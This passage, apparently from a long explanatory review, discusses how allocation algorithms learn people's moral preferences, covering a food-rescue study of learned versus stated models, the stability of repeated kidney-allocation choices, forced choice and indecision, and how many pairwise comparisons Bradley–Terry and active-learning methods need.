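| F3 (412 Food Rescue staff) | 92% | 86% | +6 |
| R1 (recipient charity) | 90% | 80% | +10 |
| R2 (recipient charity) | 90% | 76% | +14 |
| R3 (recipient charity) | 78% | 70% | +8 |
| R5 (recipient charity) | 94% | 92% | +2 |
| R7 (recipient charity) | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| V1 (volunteer) | 90% | 76% | +14 |
| V3 (volunteer) | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| V4 (two volunteers, a couple) | 78% | 82% | −4 |
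| V5 (volunteer) | 56% | 80% | −24 |
| V6 (volunteer) | 68% | 88% | −20 |
| Average | 83% | 78% | +5 |

The learned model was more accurate for ten people and the stated model for three, with one tie. R5's two models were practically level, since the two-percentage-point gap between them amounts to a single answer. The learned model's average lead of five points is uncertain because the gaps vary so much from person to person. A paired t-test on the 14 differences gives a p-value of about 0.20. Lee and colleagues make no general claim about which kind of model is more accurate.

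V5's result is the oddest because the learned model predicted V5's answers little better than a coin toss, while V5's scoring sheet predicted 40 of the same 50. Those answers mostly followed a rule, so the learned model must have failed either because of the earlier answers used to fit it or because a linear model could not represent the rule. Lee and colleagues noticed that learned models tended to be inaccurate for participants who said they applied their rules inconsistently.

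### The reasons they gave

Fourteen of the 15 said they cared most about how closely the model matched their beliefs. Many of those who chose the learned model had built it last, so it reflected their current thinking. Others felt that it balanced the features with more nuance, and some preferred its straight lines to their own scoring sheets, where scores often jumped from one band to the next.

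Four of the five who chose the stated model said it was better at weighing the features that mattered and leaving out those that didn't. They disagreed with parts of the learned model, such as a score that rose steadily with the size of the organisation.

The fifth was R2, who directs a shelter and food pantry. His learned model predicted 45 of his 50 answers and his scoring sheet only 38, but he trusted neither the learned model nor the answers used to build it. He thought people should make policy by defining principles rather than deciding case by case, so he wanted to write a rule and accept its results.

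F3, who makes allocation decisions at 412 Food Rescue, by contrast chose her learned model, because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice. The comparisons had made her think of daily operations, and that model gave heavy weight to practical matters such as travel time. When writing her scoring sheet, she had thought about ideal matching and favoured features related to equity, such as income and poverty. She found the stated model appealing as a way to push herself beyond operational thinking.

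Other participants noticed a similar difference between the tasks. Many said the comparisons felt emotional because they brought real organisations to mind. V1 called writing the scores "robotic", while R3 found it easier than the comparisons because it took the emotion out of the decision. R2 and F3 may therefore disagree more about which state of mind should set the policy than about their own models.

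### Does ten to five favour learned models?

If people were equally likely to choose either model, a split at least as uneven as ten to five would occur about 30% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the share who would choose the learned model is about 38% to 88%. If the true preference were two to one, a study would need about 70 people to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from an even split.

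The order of the sessions also helped the learned model. Participants who retrained it did so after writing the scoring sheet, so they could update it with what they had learned from writing the sheet. V1 decided while writing the sheet that an organisation's size should not matter, then answered the new comparisons with that rule in mind. A learned model fitted to such answers partly reflects the person's stated rule. The delay alone could also matter, because people's priorities can change over time. A practitioner interviewed for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), who had worked on an AI system for resource allocation, said that many stakeholders had very different priorities by the end of the process.

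The 50 test questions also favoured the learned model, because they were the same kind of question it was built from. Any emphasis that comparisons encourage, such as F3's attention to travel time, therefore helped the learned model. The scoring sheet was corrected using only three to five pairs. It still did better for V4, V5 and V6, which suggests that these participants could describe their priorities at least as well as the fitting procedure could recover them.

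Participants saw these test results before choosing, and the totals are consistent with nearly everyone having followed them. The nine people other than R2 whose learned model was more accurate, plus F1, would make up the total of ten. R2, the three people whose scoring sheet was more accurate, and R7, whose models tied, would make up the total of five. The totals would be the same if equal numbers had gone against the test results in each direction, but the match still means that the choices cannot be treated as evidence independent of the accuracy figures.

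Some participants could probably tell which model was which even though the names were hidden. A scoring sheet with bands produces a graph with steps, while a linear model produces straight lines, so people who remembered their own bands could have recognised them. R2 said he chose the stated model because of how he had made it, which suggests he had guessed which one it was. But he may have settled on this reason during the interview, after the researcher had told him which model was his.

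Participants also could not reject both models. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that collecting and combining preferences in this way is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm, and the problem in its title arises even in this small test. Both of R7's models got 13 of the 50 answers wrong, and R7's choice between them shows only which one seemed better. Eight participants left before the third session and never chose a model, but the researchers' final algorithm still used 23 models, one for each original participant.

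### What does a person's approval tell us?

Someone may approve of a model because they recognise themselves in it. F3 saw her working habits in the learned model, which predicted 92% of her answers. Recognition shows that a model resembles the person, but people can recognise habits they would rather not have. F3 considered this possibility and decided that her practical priorities were right. Another dispatcher might have looked at the same graph and decided to change their habits.

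Participants may also approve of a model because of how it is presented. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) found that people with and without a background in AI both placed unwarranted faith in numbers when judging explanations of an AI system. None of the food study's participants had a background in programming, and they spent more than an hour with graphs, scores and worked calculations. V1 had doubted that an algorithm could help with such decisions, but trusted it "wholeheartedly" by the end of the third session, after seeing the work behind the models and how they performed. D2 considered the final algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. These may be good reasons to trust a project, but they are little evidence that a particular weight on poverty is right for V1 or D2.

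Explaining a model can also change the view it is supposed to match. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants faced an AI model whose moral judgements differed from theirs. In response, some tried to take a more rational stance, even though they did not regard the AI as the final authority on what was moral or rational. The AI had not learned from the participants' own choices, so it is unclear whether they would yield more readily to a model presented as their own creation or feel freer to correct it.

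The most useful kind of approval is considered agreement, in which a person understands what the model does, has seen where it contradicts them and still wants it to represent them. R2's approval probably qualifies. The researchers showed him all 12 test pairs on which his scoring sheet contradicted his answers, and he kept the sheet. However, someone determined to follow a rule whatever its results would also have kept a bad rule. It would help to know whether any of the 12 cases could have led him to change the sheet.

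A person can agree on reflection that a model represents them and still not want it to decide alone. Nearly all the food study's participants were glad that a human dispatcher would make the final decision, so they were approving a model that would help advise someone. Of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed about kidney allocation, 13 thought AI could be useful, but 17 urged caution and wanted substantial human oversight.

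Later studies give only a little more evidence. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), a system learned from three people's behaviour how they liked an AI interface to ask for their input, and they inspected the resulting profiles. All three generally agreed with their profiles, and one mentioned getting "the broad strokes". But people readily accept vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone, and these participants had no one else's profile to compare with their own. Their preferences for using the profiles are more informative than their agreement. They preferred adjusting six sliders to choosing among individual interface elements, and they wanted one profile that they could change when a task required it.

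*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) reports a study in which nine people discussed Moral Machine dilemmas with a system that built a personal model from the conversation. They took about 18 minutes on average, and most felt able to explain how they made their decisions. This shows confidence in their own explanations but doesn't establish whether they would have approved of the resulting models.

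### Why reject an accurate model?

Even a small fitting error can produce a rule that the person objects to, such as a preference for larger organisations. Suppose a volunteer's true weights are 3 for poverty, −2 for travel time and zero for size, with the features rescaled as before. After 50 comparisons, the program gets the first two weights right but gives size a weight of 0.5. An error like this would be ordinary, because the standard error of the size weight would be about 0.8 with random pairs and Bradley–Terry noise.

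The false weight would change the model's preferred charity in only about 4% of random pairs, or two in a test of 50. But on a graph, the volunteer would see a line rising with charity size and could immediately object that bigger charities deserve no advantage. Her objection would be correct and more informative than the test score. The error would also matter when the model is used, because large charities would win the close cases week after week.

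The same graph could appear for a volunteer who does favour large charities without noticing it, and she might then reject a correct description of her choices. More comparisons between charities that differ mainly in size would distinguish the two volunteers, because only a false weight would shrink towards zero. The second volunteer would still have to decide whether she stands by her preference for large charities.

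Reasons matter more when a model's decisions help or harm someone else. Keswani and colleagues cite research by Lima and others, who found that people expect an AI system to justify its moral decisions to the same extent as a human would. A charity that loses a delivery because of its size could reasonably ask the volunteer why size counted, and the model's accuracy in predicting the volunteer's answers would be a weak justification.

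### A fairer test

A better experiment would randomly assign half the participants to write their rules first and half to make comparisons first. Everyone would then update both models just before inspecting them, so that neither was out of date. The researchers could hide which method produced each model by converting both into points for the same bands, which would give the learned model steps too. Participants would judge each model separately before seeing any accuracy figures, and could accept both or neither.

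They should also see decoys, which are other people's models. If each person looked for their own model among four, they would guess correctly a quarter of the time, so nine correct picks from 20 people would be unlikely to be luck. The earlier studies of judges used a similar recognition test. The decoys need careful selection because two people's models can be nearly identical. In the first experiment of *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, which fitted models using logistic regression, two different people's models agreed on as many as 96.7% of all possible comparisons, while models fitted to one person's answers from different sessions agreed on at most 89.6%. Part of this difference arises because single-session models are based on fewer answers. Even a simulated judge with perfectly consistent answers reached only 91.7%. Nobody could fairly be expected to tell their own model from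 a decoy that similar, so each decoy should disagree with it on, say, a fifth of all pairs.

The researchers could avoid favouring the learned model by adding a task that neither model was built from. For example, they could run both models on the same week of donations and ask participants which set of deliveries they prefer. Participants could then also express preferences about the overall distribution.

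Finally, participants should be free to edit the models. Flanigan and Si recommend models built from considerations that people can recognise and revise, and the revisions would reveal more than a choice between X and Y. Someone who changes only the size weight, setting it to zero, has accepted most of the learned model and identified its fault, while someone who rewrites every weight has rejected it, even if it was accurate. Asking participants again a few weeks later, with the labels swapped, would show whether they still approved of the same model.

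## Why do people answer the same comparison differently?

People's approval of a model can change from one week to the next, and so can the answers used to build it. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* measured how often answers change. The researchers recruited people online and showed them 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs, shown once in the first experiment and twice in the second. The analysis covered the 19 people in the first experiment and the 52 in the second who gave at least 300 answers.

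The researchers designed three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. In one easy pair from the second experiment, patient A would gain 20 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while patient B would gain 5 years and had no dependents. In a controversial pair, patient A would gain 25 years and could work 10 hours a week after the transplant. Patient B would gain 20 years, could work 30 hours and had waited 2 years longer.

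Participants in the second experiment gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs. The table shows the controversial pairs.

| Pair | Answers favouring patient A | Average stability | Average time, usual answer | Average time, other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63% | 85.8% | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| Second | 53% | 86.4% | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Third | 72% | 87.9% | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

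Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs. Most people had a clear usual answer to the second pair, so the even split in the pooled answers comes mainly from people disagreeing with each other. The first experiment described patients by only four features. On the pairs designed to be controversial, where the patients differed on three of those features, stability ranged from 90% to 95%.

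The researchers shuffled the order of the features and switched the patients between left and right, so that people would be less likely to recognise a pair. Some of the changed answers may therefore be reactions to the layout. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated six pairs with 404 people over three to five sessions and also shuffled the display. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average.

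### What made an answer unstable?

Carelessness explains little of this instability. Random clicking would affect the easy pairs as often as the controversial ones, but people departed from their usual answer on the easy pairs at most 1% of the time. Random clicking can therefore account for about one of the 12 to 14 percentage points of instability on the controversial pairs. Slower answers weren't more stable. In the second experiment, average stability across the six pairs was 93% for all answers and 92% for those that took at least nine seconds. On the controversial pairs, people took longer when they gave their less usual answer.

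The number of features on which the patients differed also explained little. Whether the differences favoured the same patient seems to matter more. The easy pair described above differed on all five features, but so did the three controversial ones. In the larger study by Keswani and colleagues, the two easiest pairs differed on all eight features, with seven favouring the same patient. Two harder pairs differed on only four features, two favouring each patient, and people's answers to them were less stable.

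In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, the best predictor of how consistently a person answered a comparison was the gap between the two patients' scores. The researchers calculated these scores by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers. Across the controversial pairs, the Spearman correlation between the gap and the person's consistency was 0.54, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs in the same order.

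Part of that correlation may be circular, because the fit included the answers to the repeated pairs. If someone split evenly on a pair, that would bring the fitted scores for its two patients closer. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by fitting the weights only to pairs they did not repeat, and still found less stable answers where the gap in scores was small. This makes it harder to learn a person's weights, because close pairs are the most informative about where the person's preference switches from one patient to the other, but they also get the least reliable answers.

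### Models built from different sessions

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* also examined the pairs that it did not repeat. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then checked how often two models of the same person chose the same patient across all possible pairs. For comparison, they simulated a person who answered the same questions by always following one ordered list of features, such as longest wait first and then most dependents. They fitted models to those answers too.

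| Models compared | Random forest, first / second experiment | Logistic regression, first / second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% / 80% | 85% / 83% |
| Simulated person, different sessions | 88% / 89% | 90% / 89% |
| Different people, all sessions | 75% / 73% | 80% / 78% |

The simulated person never changed their mind, so their session models disagree because each was fitted to only about 60 answers. In the second experiment, the random forests disagreed on 20% of pairs for real people and 11% for the simulated one. Small samples and a model type that does not quite match the rule could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between a real person's session models.

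The researchers interpret the remaining disagreement between session models as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. Some people probably do revise their views permanently, but the comparison with the simulated person doesn't establish this, because the simulated person never made random errors. Real people with fixed weights could still answer close pairs inconsistently, and their session models would then disagree more than the simulated person's.

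The table also makes people look less distinctive than they are. Models built from one person's separate sessions agreed with each other only five to seven points more often than different people's models did. But the models compared between people used each person's answers from every session, so they contained less sampling error and agreed more often than single-session models would have.

### The ceiling on accuracy

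Response stability caps a model's accuracy: if someone gives their usual answer to a question 86% of the time, no fixed prediction can be right more often than that in the long run. Imitating the inconsistency makes things worse. A model that picked the usual answer at random 86% of the time would match the person only when both gave the usual answer or both gave the other one:

0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76

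By the same calculation, this person would contradict themselves 24% of the time when asked the question twice.

A model's expected accuracy on a whole test can be no higher than the average stability of the test's questions. The six repeated pairs in the second experiment averaged 93% stability. If randomly drawn pairs were equally stable, a perfect model would predict about 93% of the answers. Cousins and colleagues' logistic classifier, fitted to choices from this experiment, reached 89%, so better models could gain only about four points. This may be why their more flexible models improved accuracy so little. The calculation is rough because nobody repeated the random pairs, which may have been easier or harder on average than the six chosen ones.

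Measured stability also slightly overstates the ceiling on prediction accuracy, because the usual answer is whichever one happened to come up more often. Someone who answered the same comparison 20 times by tossing a coin would appear about 59% stable on average, although no prediction could be right more than half the time.

Keswani and colleagues found that predictions were less accurate for people with less stable answers. They trained a neural network on each person's choices and tested it on that person's held-out answers. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people below the median on both answer stability and agreement between their session models than for people above the median on both. A designer who sees only the accuracy figures could conclude that the model is wrong for the first group, when much of the error may be unavoidable.

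### Random variation and missing facts

The random utility model is the simplest explanation for changing answers. Under Bradley–Terry, a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time if the preferred patient's score is 1.8 higher, and 99% of the time if it is 4.6 higher. This fits the finding that answers are more stable when the gap between the fitted scores is larger. If the explanation is right, a program can average out the variation by collecting more answers, and the changes show only that the person sees the two patients as close.

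A similar pattern would appear if people filled in missing facts differently each time. A kidney patient's description may give the number of child dependents but not their ages. Someone who pictures a toddler on Monday and a teenager on Thursday can choose differently without changing any weights. An imagined detail is most likely to change the answer when the two patients are otherwise close, so answers would again be more stable when the fitted gap is larger. In the food example, a volunteer might assume one day that recipient B received the previous delivery, and the next day that A did.

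Adding the missing fact to the comparison would solve this problem. With more answers alone, the model would just learn an average over whatever people imagined. If researchers stated the children's ages and answers became more stable even though the choice was no easier, that would be evidence that people had been guessing. None of the studies with repeated pairs tried this.

### Indecision that a forced choice hides

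A person may also have no decisive answer and give one only because the survey requires it. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people can decline to choose. They showed two groups 15 pairs of kidney patients. One group of 62 people could choose either patient or "flip a coin", while the other group of 60 had to choose a patient.

| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
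|---|---|---|---|
| Coin available | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Choice forced | 751 | 149 | not offered |

People with the coin used it for 275 answers, or 30% of their total. If undecided people chose at random when forced, splitting those 275 answers evenly between the two patients would reproduce the forced group's result in the second row. The even split gives the more popular patient 77% of all answers, but the forced group gave that patient 83%. If the groups were alike and the decisive answers would have stayed the same without the coin, undecided people must have chosen the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced.

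On one pair of patients, 35 of the 62 people who could flip a coin did so, yet 54 of the 60 people without that option chose the same patient. Forcing a choice can make indecision look like near-unanimity. The researchers describe two patients who were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly picked the patient who drank less, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could. Someone might break the tie this way every time and so give perfectly stable answers, even though they don't think such a small difference should decide who gets a kidney.

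People who ask for a coin flip may not always be undecided, since a person can be sure that a lottery is the fairest way to choose between two patients. A survey could distinguish the two cases by offering both a coin flip and an option labelled "I cannot decide".

In a second experiment, McElfresh and colleagues compared several formal models of when people decline to choose. They gave each of 132 people 40 random pairs, with the option to flip a coin instead of choosing, and analysed the 106 people who flipped at least once. They fitted the models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half.

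| Model | When the person tends to decline | People it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Small gap | The patients' scores are close | 29 |
| Large gap | The patients' scores are far apart | 11 |
| Both low | Both patients have low scores | 8 |
| Both high | Both patients have high scores | 22 |
| Conflict | Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |

A neural network fitted 30 people best, a standard logit model five and a random guesser one. In the small-gap model, the probability of declining is

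P(flip) = exp(λ) / (exp(λ) + exp(d) + exp(−d))

where d is the gap between the patients' scores and λ sets how readily the person declines. If λ is 1, the person flips a coin 58% of the time when the patients tie, 47% when the gap is 1 and 27% when it is 2.

Different models fit different people best, possibly because people decline for different reasons. The small-gap and both-high models typically gave a held-out answer a probability of about 43% or 44%, compared with 41% for the standard logit model. With only 20 test answers per person, these differences are too small to identify any one person's reason with confidence.

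The researchers also fitted the models to answers from 132 people who had to choose one of the two patients. Both gap models predicted these choices better than the standard logit did, and the researchers take this as a sign that the gap models describe forced choices more accurately. But both models count the gap twice, adding it to one patient's score and subtracting it from the other's. Because the researchers limited every weight to between −1 and 1, counting the gap twice let these models represent sharper preferences than the logit could. That may explain why they predicted better, even if people had no hidden indecision.

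### Conflict and indifference

Flanigan and Si trace indecision to a person's separate priorities instead of the final scores. Their model adds up the evidence for each option without letting the two sides cancel out. If there is too little evidence on either side, the person is indifferent. If there is enough evidence overall but the two sides are nearly balanced, the person is conflicted. With B standing for the evidence in favour of recipient B and A for the evidence in favour of recipient A, conflict occurs when

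|B − A| < τ × (B + A)

where τ (tau) is the person's threshold for a decisive answer.

In the food donation example, with weights of 0.6 for poverty and 0.4 for travel, recipient B's higher poverty rate gives B 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36, and recipient A's shorter drive gives A 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.20. The difference is 0.16, or 29% of the total of 0.56. A person with a threshold of 25% chooses B, while one with a threshold of 40% is conflicted. If the two recipients were almost identical in distance and poverty, there would be little evidence for either, and both people would be indifferent. A single score would show both conflict and indifference as a small lead.

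Flanigan and Si looked for signs of this kind of conflict in transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, coding them by hand and with a language model. The signs were hedging, back-and-forth reasoning, saying the choice was hard, and discomfort with choosing. Eighteen people showed at least one sign, and eight did so on at least two of their three comparisons. The interviewers had chosen two of the three pairs because they were difficult, so such signs would probably be less common in an ordinary survey.

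The interviews also suggest that people sometimes settle indecision systematically rather than at random. The participant who compared 10 years of life with 20 described being "in a spot of indecisiveness", then chose the longer gain. Someone who always falls back on years gained when undecided will answer consistently, and a program that learns from those answers will overestimate how much years matter to them.

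### What forced answers do to a learned model

Flanigan and Si simulated the effect of such habits. In each of 40 runs, an imaginary person with random weights on five features compared candidates for a scarce good. A program chose the questions and learned the weights, assuming every answer followed a Bradley–Terry model. The simulated people followed that model only when they had a decisive view. When conflicted or indifferent, they used one of three habits: tossing a coin, going by the most important feature that clearly separated the two candidates, or choosing the candidate more like themselves.

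All three habits distorted the weights. The total error was 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, compared with almost none when people always followed the assumed model. The next table shows the effect on decisions among five candidates. The average loss is how far the learned model's choice typically fell short of the best candidate, as a share of the gap between the best and worst candidates. The largest loss is the model's worst shortfall as a share of the biggest gap available in any decision.

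| Habit when undecided | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Use the most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the most similar candidate | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because candidates who leave a person undecided often have similar total scores, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. Systematic bias in the weights is more troubling. Settling these choices by coin toss did not shift the weights consistently in one direction, but people who went by their most important feature ended up with too much weight on it in 38 of the 40 runs. For people who favoured candidates similar to themselves, the weights tilted towards their own characteristics in 35 runs.

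Repeating questions would identify only the coin tossers. People with the other two habits give the same answer every time, so they would pass a test of response stability even though their average losses were higher. Consistent answers therefore do not show that a forced answer reflects a decisive view.

In a second set of simulations, people could report that they were undecided, which can narrow down the weights more than a choice does. Without noise, someone who must choose between the two food recipients and picks B reveals only that their poverty weight is more than 0.83 times their travel weight. Suppose they can also answer "I cannot decide", and the program knows that their threshold for conflict is 25%. That answer means the ratio of their poverty weight to their travel weight is between 0.5 and about 1.4. Choosing B now means the ratio is above 1.4, and choosing A means it is below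 0.5.

With both thresholds for indecision at 0.4, the program that used reports of indecision brought the total error in the weights below 0.05, out of a possible 2, after about 25 questions, and to 0.014 after 100. After 100 questions, the error was still 0.16 with forced answers that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and 0.34 when people could decline but the program discarded those replies. Discarding them to clean a dataset removes answers about close cases and biases the ones that remain.

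Letting people report conflict and indifference separately helped hardly more than offering a single "I cannot decide" reply, which is convenient because people may find it hard to tell them apart. The program did almost as well when it had to learn each person's thresholds along with the weights. Forcing people to choose worked better only when indecision was so common that reporting it gave little information.

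These results depend on people reporting indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real respondents might report indecision too often to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the benefit may be smaller if a program does not choose the questions. The simulations are therefore a good reason to try letting real stakeholders report indecision, but they do not show that those stakeholders would need to answer fewer questions.

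### Would a written rule be more consistent?

A written rule and a learned model with fixed weights both give the same result whenever the facts are the same. Neither shows whether the person would produce the same rule or weights if they started again. Suppose a volunteer writes "never drive more than 40 minutes" on Monday but would have written 45 on Thursday. The rule doesn't record that uncertainty, and every charity between 40 and 45 minutes away loses deliveries because the service asked on Monday.

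Stated weights can vary too. Someone who gives poverty 60 points and travel 40 might split them evenly a week later. If the two features are unrelated and follow bell curves with the same spread, the change would reverse the choice in about 6% of random pairs. The effect is modest, but every reversal would favour a nearer charity over one in a poorer area. Passing variation in any one answer has less influence on a learned model, because it draws on dozens of answers, whereas a stated model may rest on a single statement made in one mood.

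Little evidence exists on how much people's stated rules vary. Keswani and colleagues asked people to score and rank the features and describe their strategy, but only once, at the end of the fifth session, so they could not test whether these descriptions are more stable than choices. In the fitted models, people with highly stable answers relied on few features, but they reported using more. A rule based on such a person's description could be consistent and still differ from their stable choices.

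Writing a rule can also resolve the inconsistency by adding a judgement that the original answers lacked. A person who sees that they chose differently on two days might realise that they had imagined children of different ages, and write a rule that accounts for age. Someone whose answers varied at random might decide that equal treatment matters more than each day's impression.

A conflicted person may have no such judgement to add. If they write that the patient with more years to gain always wins, the rule will decide every close case that way, although they never reached that conclusion about the cases themselves. They could instead write that years to gain should give a patient priority only when the difference is at least five years, and that a lottery or a human committee should decide the remaining cases. A learned model can do something similar if people were allowed to say that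 they could not decide. How close cases are decided matters to the patients even if the person writing the rule is indifferent. In the example of the two drinkers, a model built from forced answers would never give the kidney to the patient who had four drinks a week, while a coin toss would give that patient a 50% chance.

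## How many comparisons are needed?

A program can learn the weights of someone who answers inconsistently, because random variation averages out over enough answers. The number of answers it needs depends on how inconsistent the person is, how many weights the model has, which pairs the program shows and how precise the result must be.

### What one answer is worth

Statisticians use a quantity called Fisher information to measure how much an answer narrows down a weight. If only one weight is unknown, the information in a Bradley–Terry answer is

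p(1 − p)Δx²

where p is the probability that the person picks the first alternative, and Δx is the difference between the alternatives on the feature with the unknown weight. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) derives two useful properties: the information is the same whichever alternative the person picks, and the amounts from successive answers add up. The standard error of the fitted weight, which measures the typical size of its error, is 1 divided by the square root of the total.

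Suppose a program has a volunteer's travel weight, −2, and must estimate her poverty weight, which is 3. It shows her two charities, one in an area with 30 percentage points more poverty but 45 minutes farther away. On the rescaled features these gaps are 0.5 and 0.75, so they cancel out (3 × 0.5 = 2 × 0.75) and she is equally likely to pick either charity. Her answer provides 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 units of information. After 50 such answers the total is 3.125 and the standard error is 0.57. After 200 answers the standard error is 0.28, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

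| Answers | Standard error | 95% range for the poverty weight | Random pairs decided wrongly, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.57 | 1.9 to 4.1 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 2.2 to 3.8 | 1.6% |
| 200 | 0.28 | 2.4 to 3.6 | 1.1% |
| 800 | 0.14 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 0.6% |

The last column assumes that both features vary evenly and independently over their ranges. After 50 answers, this volunteer's weight on poverty could still be anywhere from slightly less than her weight on travel to twice as much, yet the program would choose the wrong charity in only about one random pair in 45. A designer who wants to show the volunteer her weights therefore needs many more answers than one who only wants to get ordinary decisions right.

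Finding the best option on a short list can take even fewer comparisons. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) notes that comparing every pair of 15 alternatives takes 105 judgements, but a knockout tournament finds the favourite in 14 if the person is consistent. The paper's method updates its ranking after each answer, then presents the highest-ranked pair the person has not yet compared.

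The choice of pairs matters as much as their number. For the same volunteer:

| The poorer charity is | Chance that she picks it | Information about the poverty weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points poorer, 6 minutes farther | 50% | 0.001 |
| 30 points poorer, 45 minutes nearer | 95% | 0.011 |
| 30 points poorer, 45 minutes farther | 50% | 0.063 |
| 36 points poorer, 30 minutes farther (recipients A and B) | 69% | 0.077 |
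| 60 points poorer, 60 minutes farther | 73% | 0.197 |

One answer about the last pair is more informative than 170 answers about the first, even though the first is an exact tie. But the service may never face such an extreme choice, and the volunteer may weigh poverty against distance differently on ordinary deliveries.

### More weights and more noise

With several unknown weights, the information becomes a matrix, which Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give as

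Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

where d is the list of differences between the two alternatives and d dᵀ is the table of all their products. The inverse of this matrix gives the variances of the fitted weights. If neither weight were known and the program repeated the most informative pair in the table above, it would learn only that the poverty weight exceeds the size of the travel weight by 1. Weights of 3 and −2 would fit, but so would 10 and −9. The program needs varied pairs to separate them.

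For Bradley–Terry answers to random pairs, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, cite a bound on the error that grows in proportion to

√((m + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here m is the number of weights, n is the number of answers and δ is the accepted risk that the error exceeds the bound. When m is large, doubling it roughly doubles the number of answers needed for the same bound. The formula includes an unknown constant, so a designer cannot use it to work out whether seven features need 50 answers or 500.

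A more consistent volunteer with the same priorities would have larger weights, such as 6 and −4. After 50 answers to the tied pair, the standard error would still be 0.57, which is 9% of a weight of 6 but 19% of a weight of 3. The less consistent volunteer would have to answer 200 questions to reach the same relative precision.

Perfect consistency can be a drawback when the pairs are badly chosen. If one charity in every pair is both poorer and nearer, a perfectly consistent volunteer always picks it, and Ge and colleagues prove that her weights cannot be learned from any number of such answers. If she instead follows a Bradley–Terry model, how often she picks the worse charity gives some information about her weights, because she makes this mistake less often when the gap in scores is large. In practice there would be few mistakes to learn from, since people hardly ever changed their answers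 to the easy kidney pairs.

### Letting earlier answers choose the next question

In active learning, the program uses the answers so far to decide what to ask next:

1. It works out which weights are still plausible.
2. It generates many candidate pairs.
3. It scores each pair by how much the answer should narrow down the weights.
4. It asks about the pair with the highest score, then starts again with the new answer.

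Suppose a volunteer always follows her weights. Let s be poverty's share of the total weight, so travel's share is 1 − s. Her true s is 0.6, but the program starts with the full range from 0 to 1. Each question can halve the remaining range.

| Question | The poorer charity is | She picks | Remaining range for s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points poorer, 30 minutes farther | Poorer | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 15 points poorer, 45 minutes farther | Nearer | 0.5 to 0.75 |
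| 3 | 27 points poorer, 45 minutes farther | Nearer | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 35 points poorer, 45 minutes farther | Poorer | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

After seven questions the range is less than 0.01 wide. If the program instead chose trade-offs at random, with tipping points spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would need about 250 questions on average, because most would test values that earlier answers had already ruled out.

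Ge and colleagues extend this search to m weights. With noiseless answers, the number of questions grows roughly as m × log(√m/ε), where ε is the error the designer will accept. Making ε ten times smaller adds only about three or four questions per weight. With random questions, the number needed to predict choices with an error rate of ε grows as (m + log(1/δ))/ε, so making ε ten times smaller takes about ten times as many questions. The two formulas are not directly comparable, because ε measures error in the weights in the first and error in predicted choices in the second. Ge and colleagues also note that active learning does not always bring such large gains for linear classifiers. In their method, the program can invent any pair it needs, but a food service might want to show only charities that could exist.

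The saving is also large when the aim is to rank a fixed list. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) assumes that the items have positions in a d-dimensional space and that the ranking follows distances there. The number of well-chosen comparisons needed then grows as d × log n for n items, while comparisons chosen at random must cover almost every pair. Going from 100 items to 10,000 doubles log n but raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to about 50 million.

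Noise undermines the simple halving method. If the volunteer follows a Bradley–Terry model with weights of 3 and −2, she gives the answers in the table with probabilities of 62%, 68%, 54% and 56%. She gives all four only about 13% of the time, and a single wrong answer permanently excludes her true weights. Ge and colleagues handle noise by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. The third question would need nearly 500 repeats for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

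### When active learning stops helping

Bayesian programs avoid this problem by making some weights more probable after each answer without ruling any out. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* tests one of them, along with a program that asks about whichever pair its current model finds closest to a tie. For each question, both programs choose from 1,000 new candidate pairs. The researchers simulated people who weighed 3 to 15 features and answered 5 to 50 comparisons, then measured how well the fitted model predicted their choices on 1,000 held-out pairs. When the simulated people had fixed linear weights and made no errors, both programs always led to better predictions than random questions did. The researchers then dropped these assumptions one at a time.

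| Complication | Bayesian program compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Answers contain noise but the weights stay fixed | Better, even with a lot of noise |
| The weights vary from one question to the next | Better only if the variation is small |
| The weights change once, with 5 features | Often better again within 10 to 20 questions |
| The weights change after 20 or 30 questions, with 10 features | Similar or worse in many cases |
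| The person follows a tree of if-then rules | Slightly better with many features, similar or worse with few |
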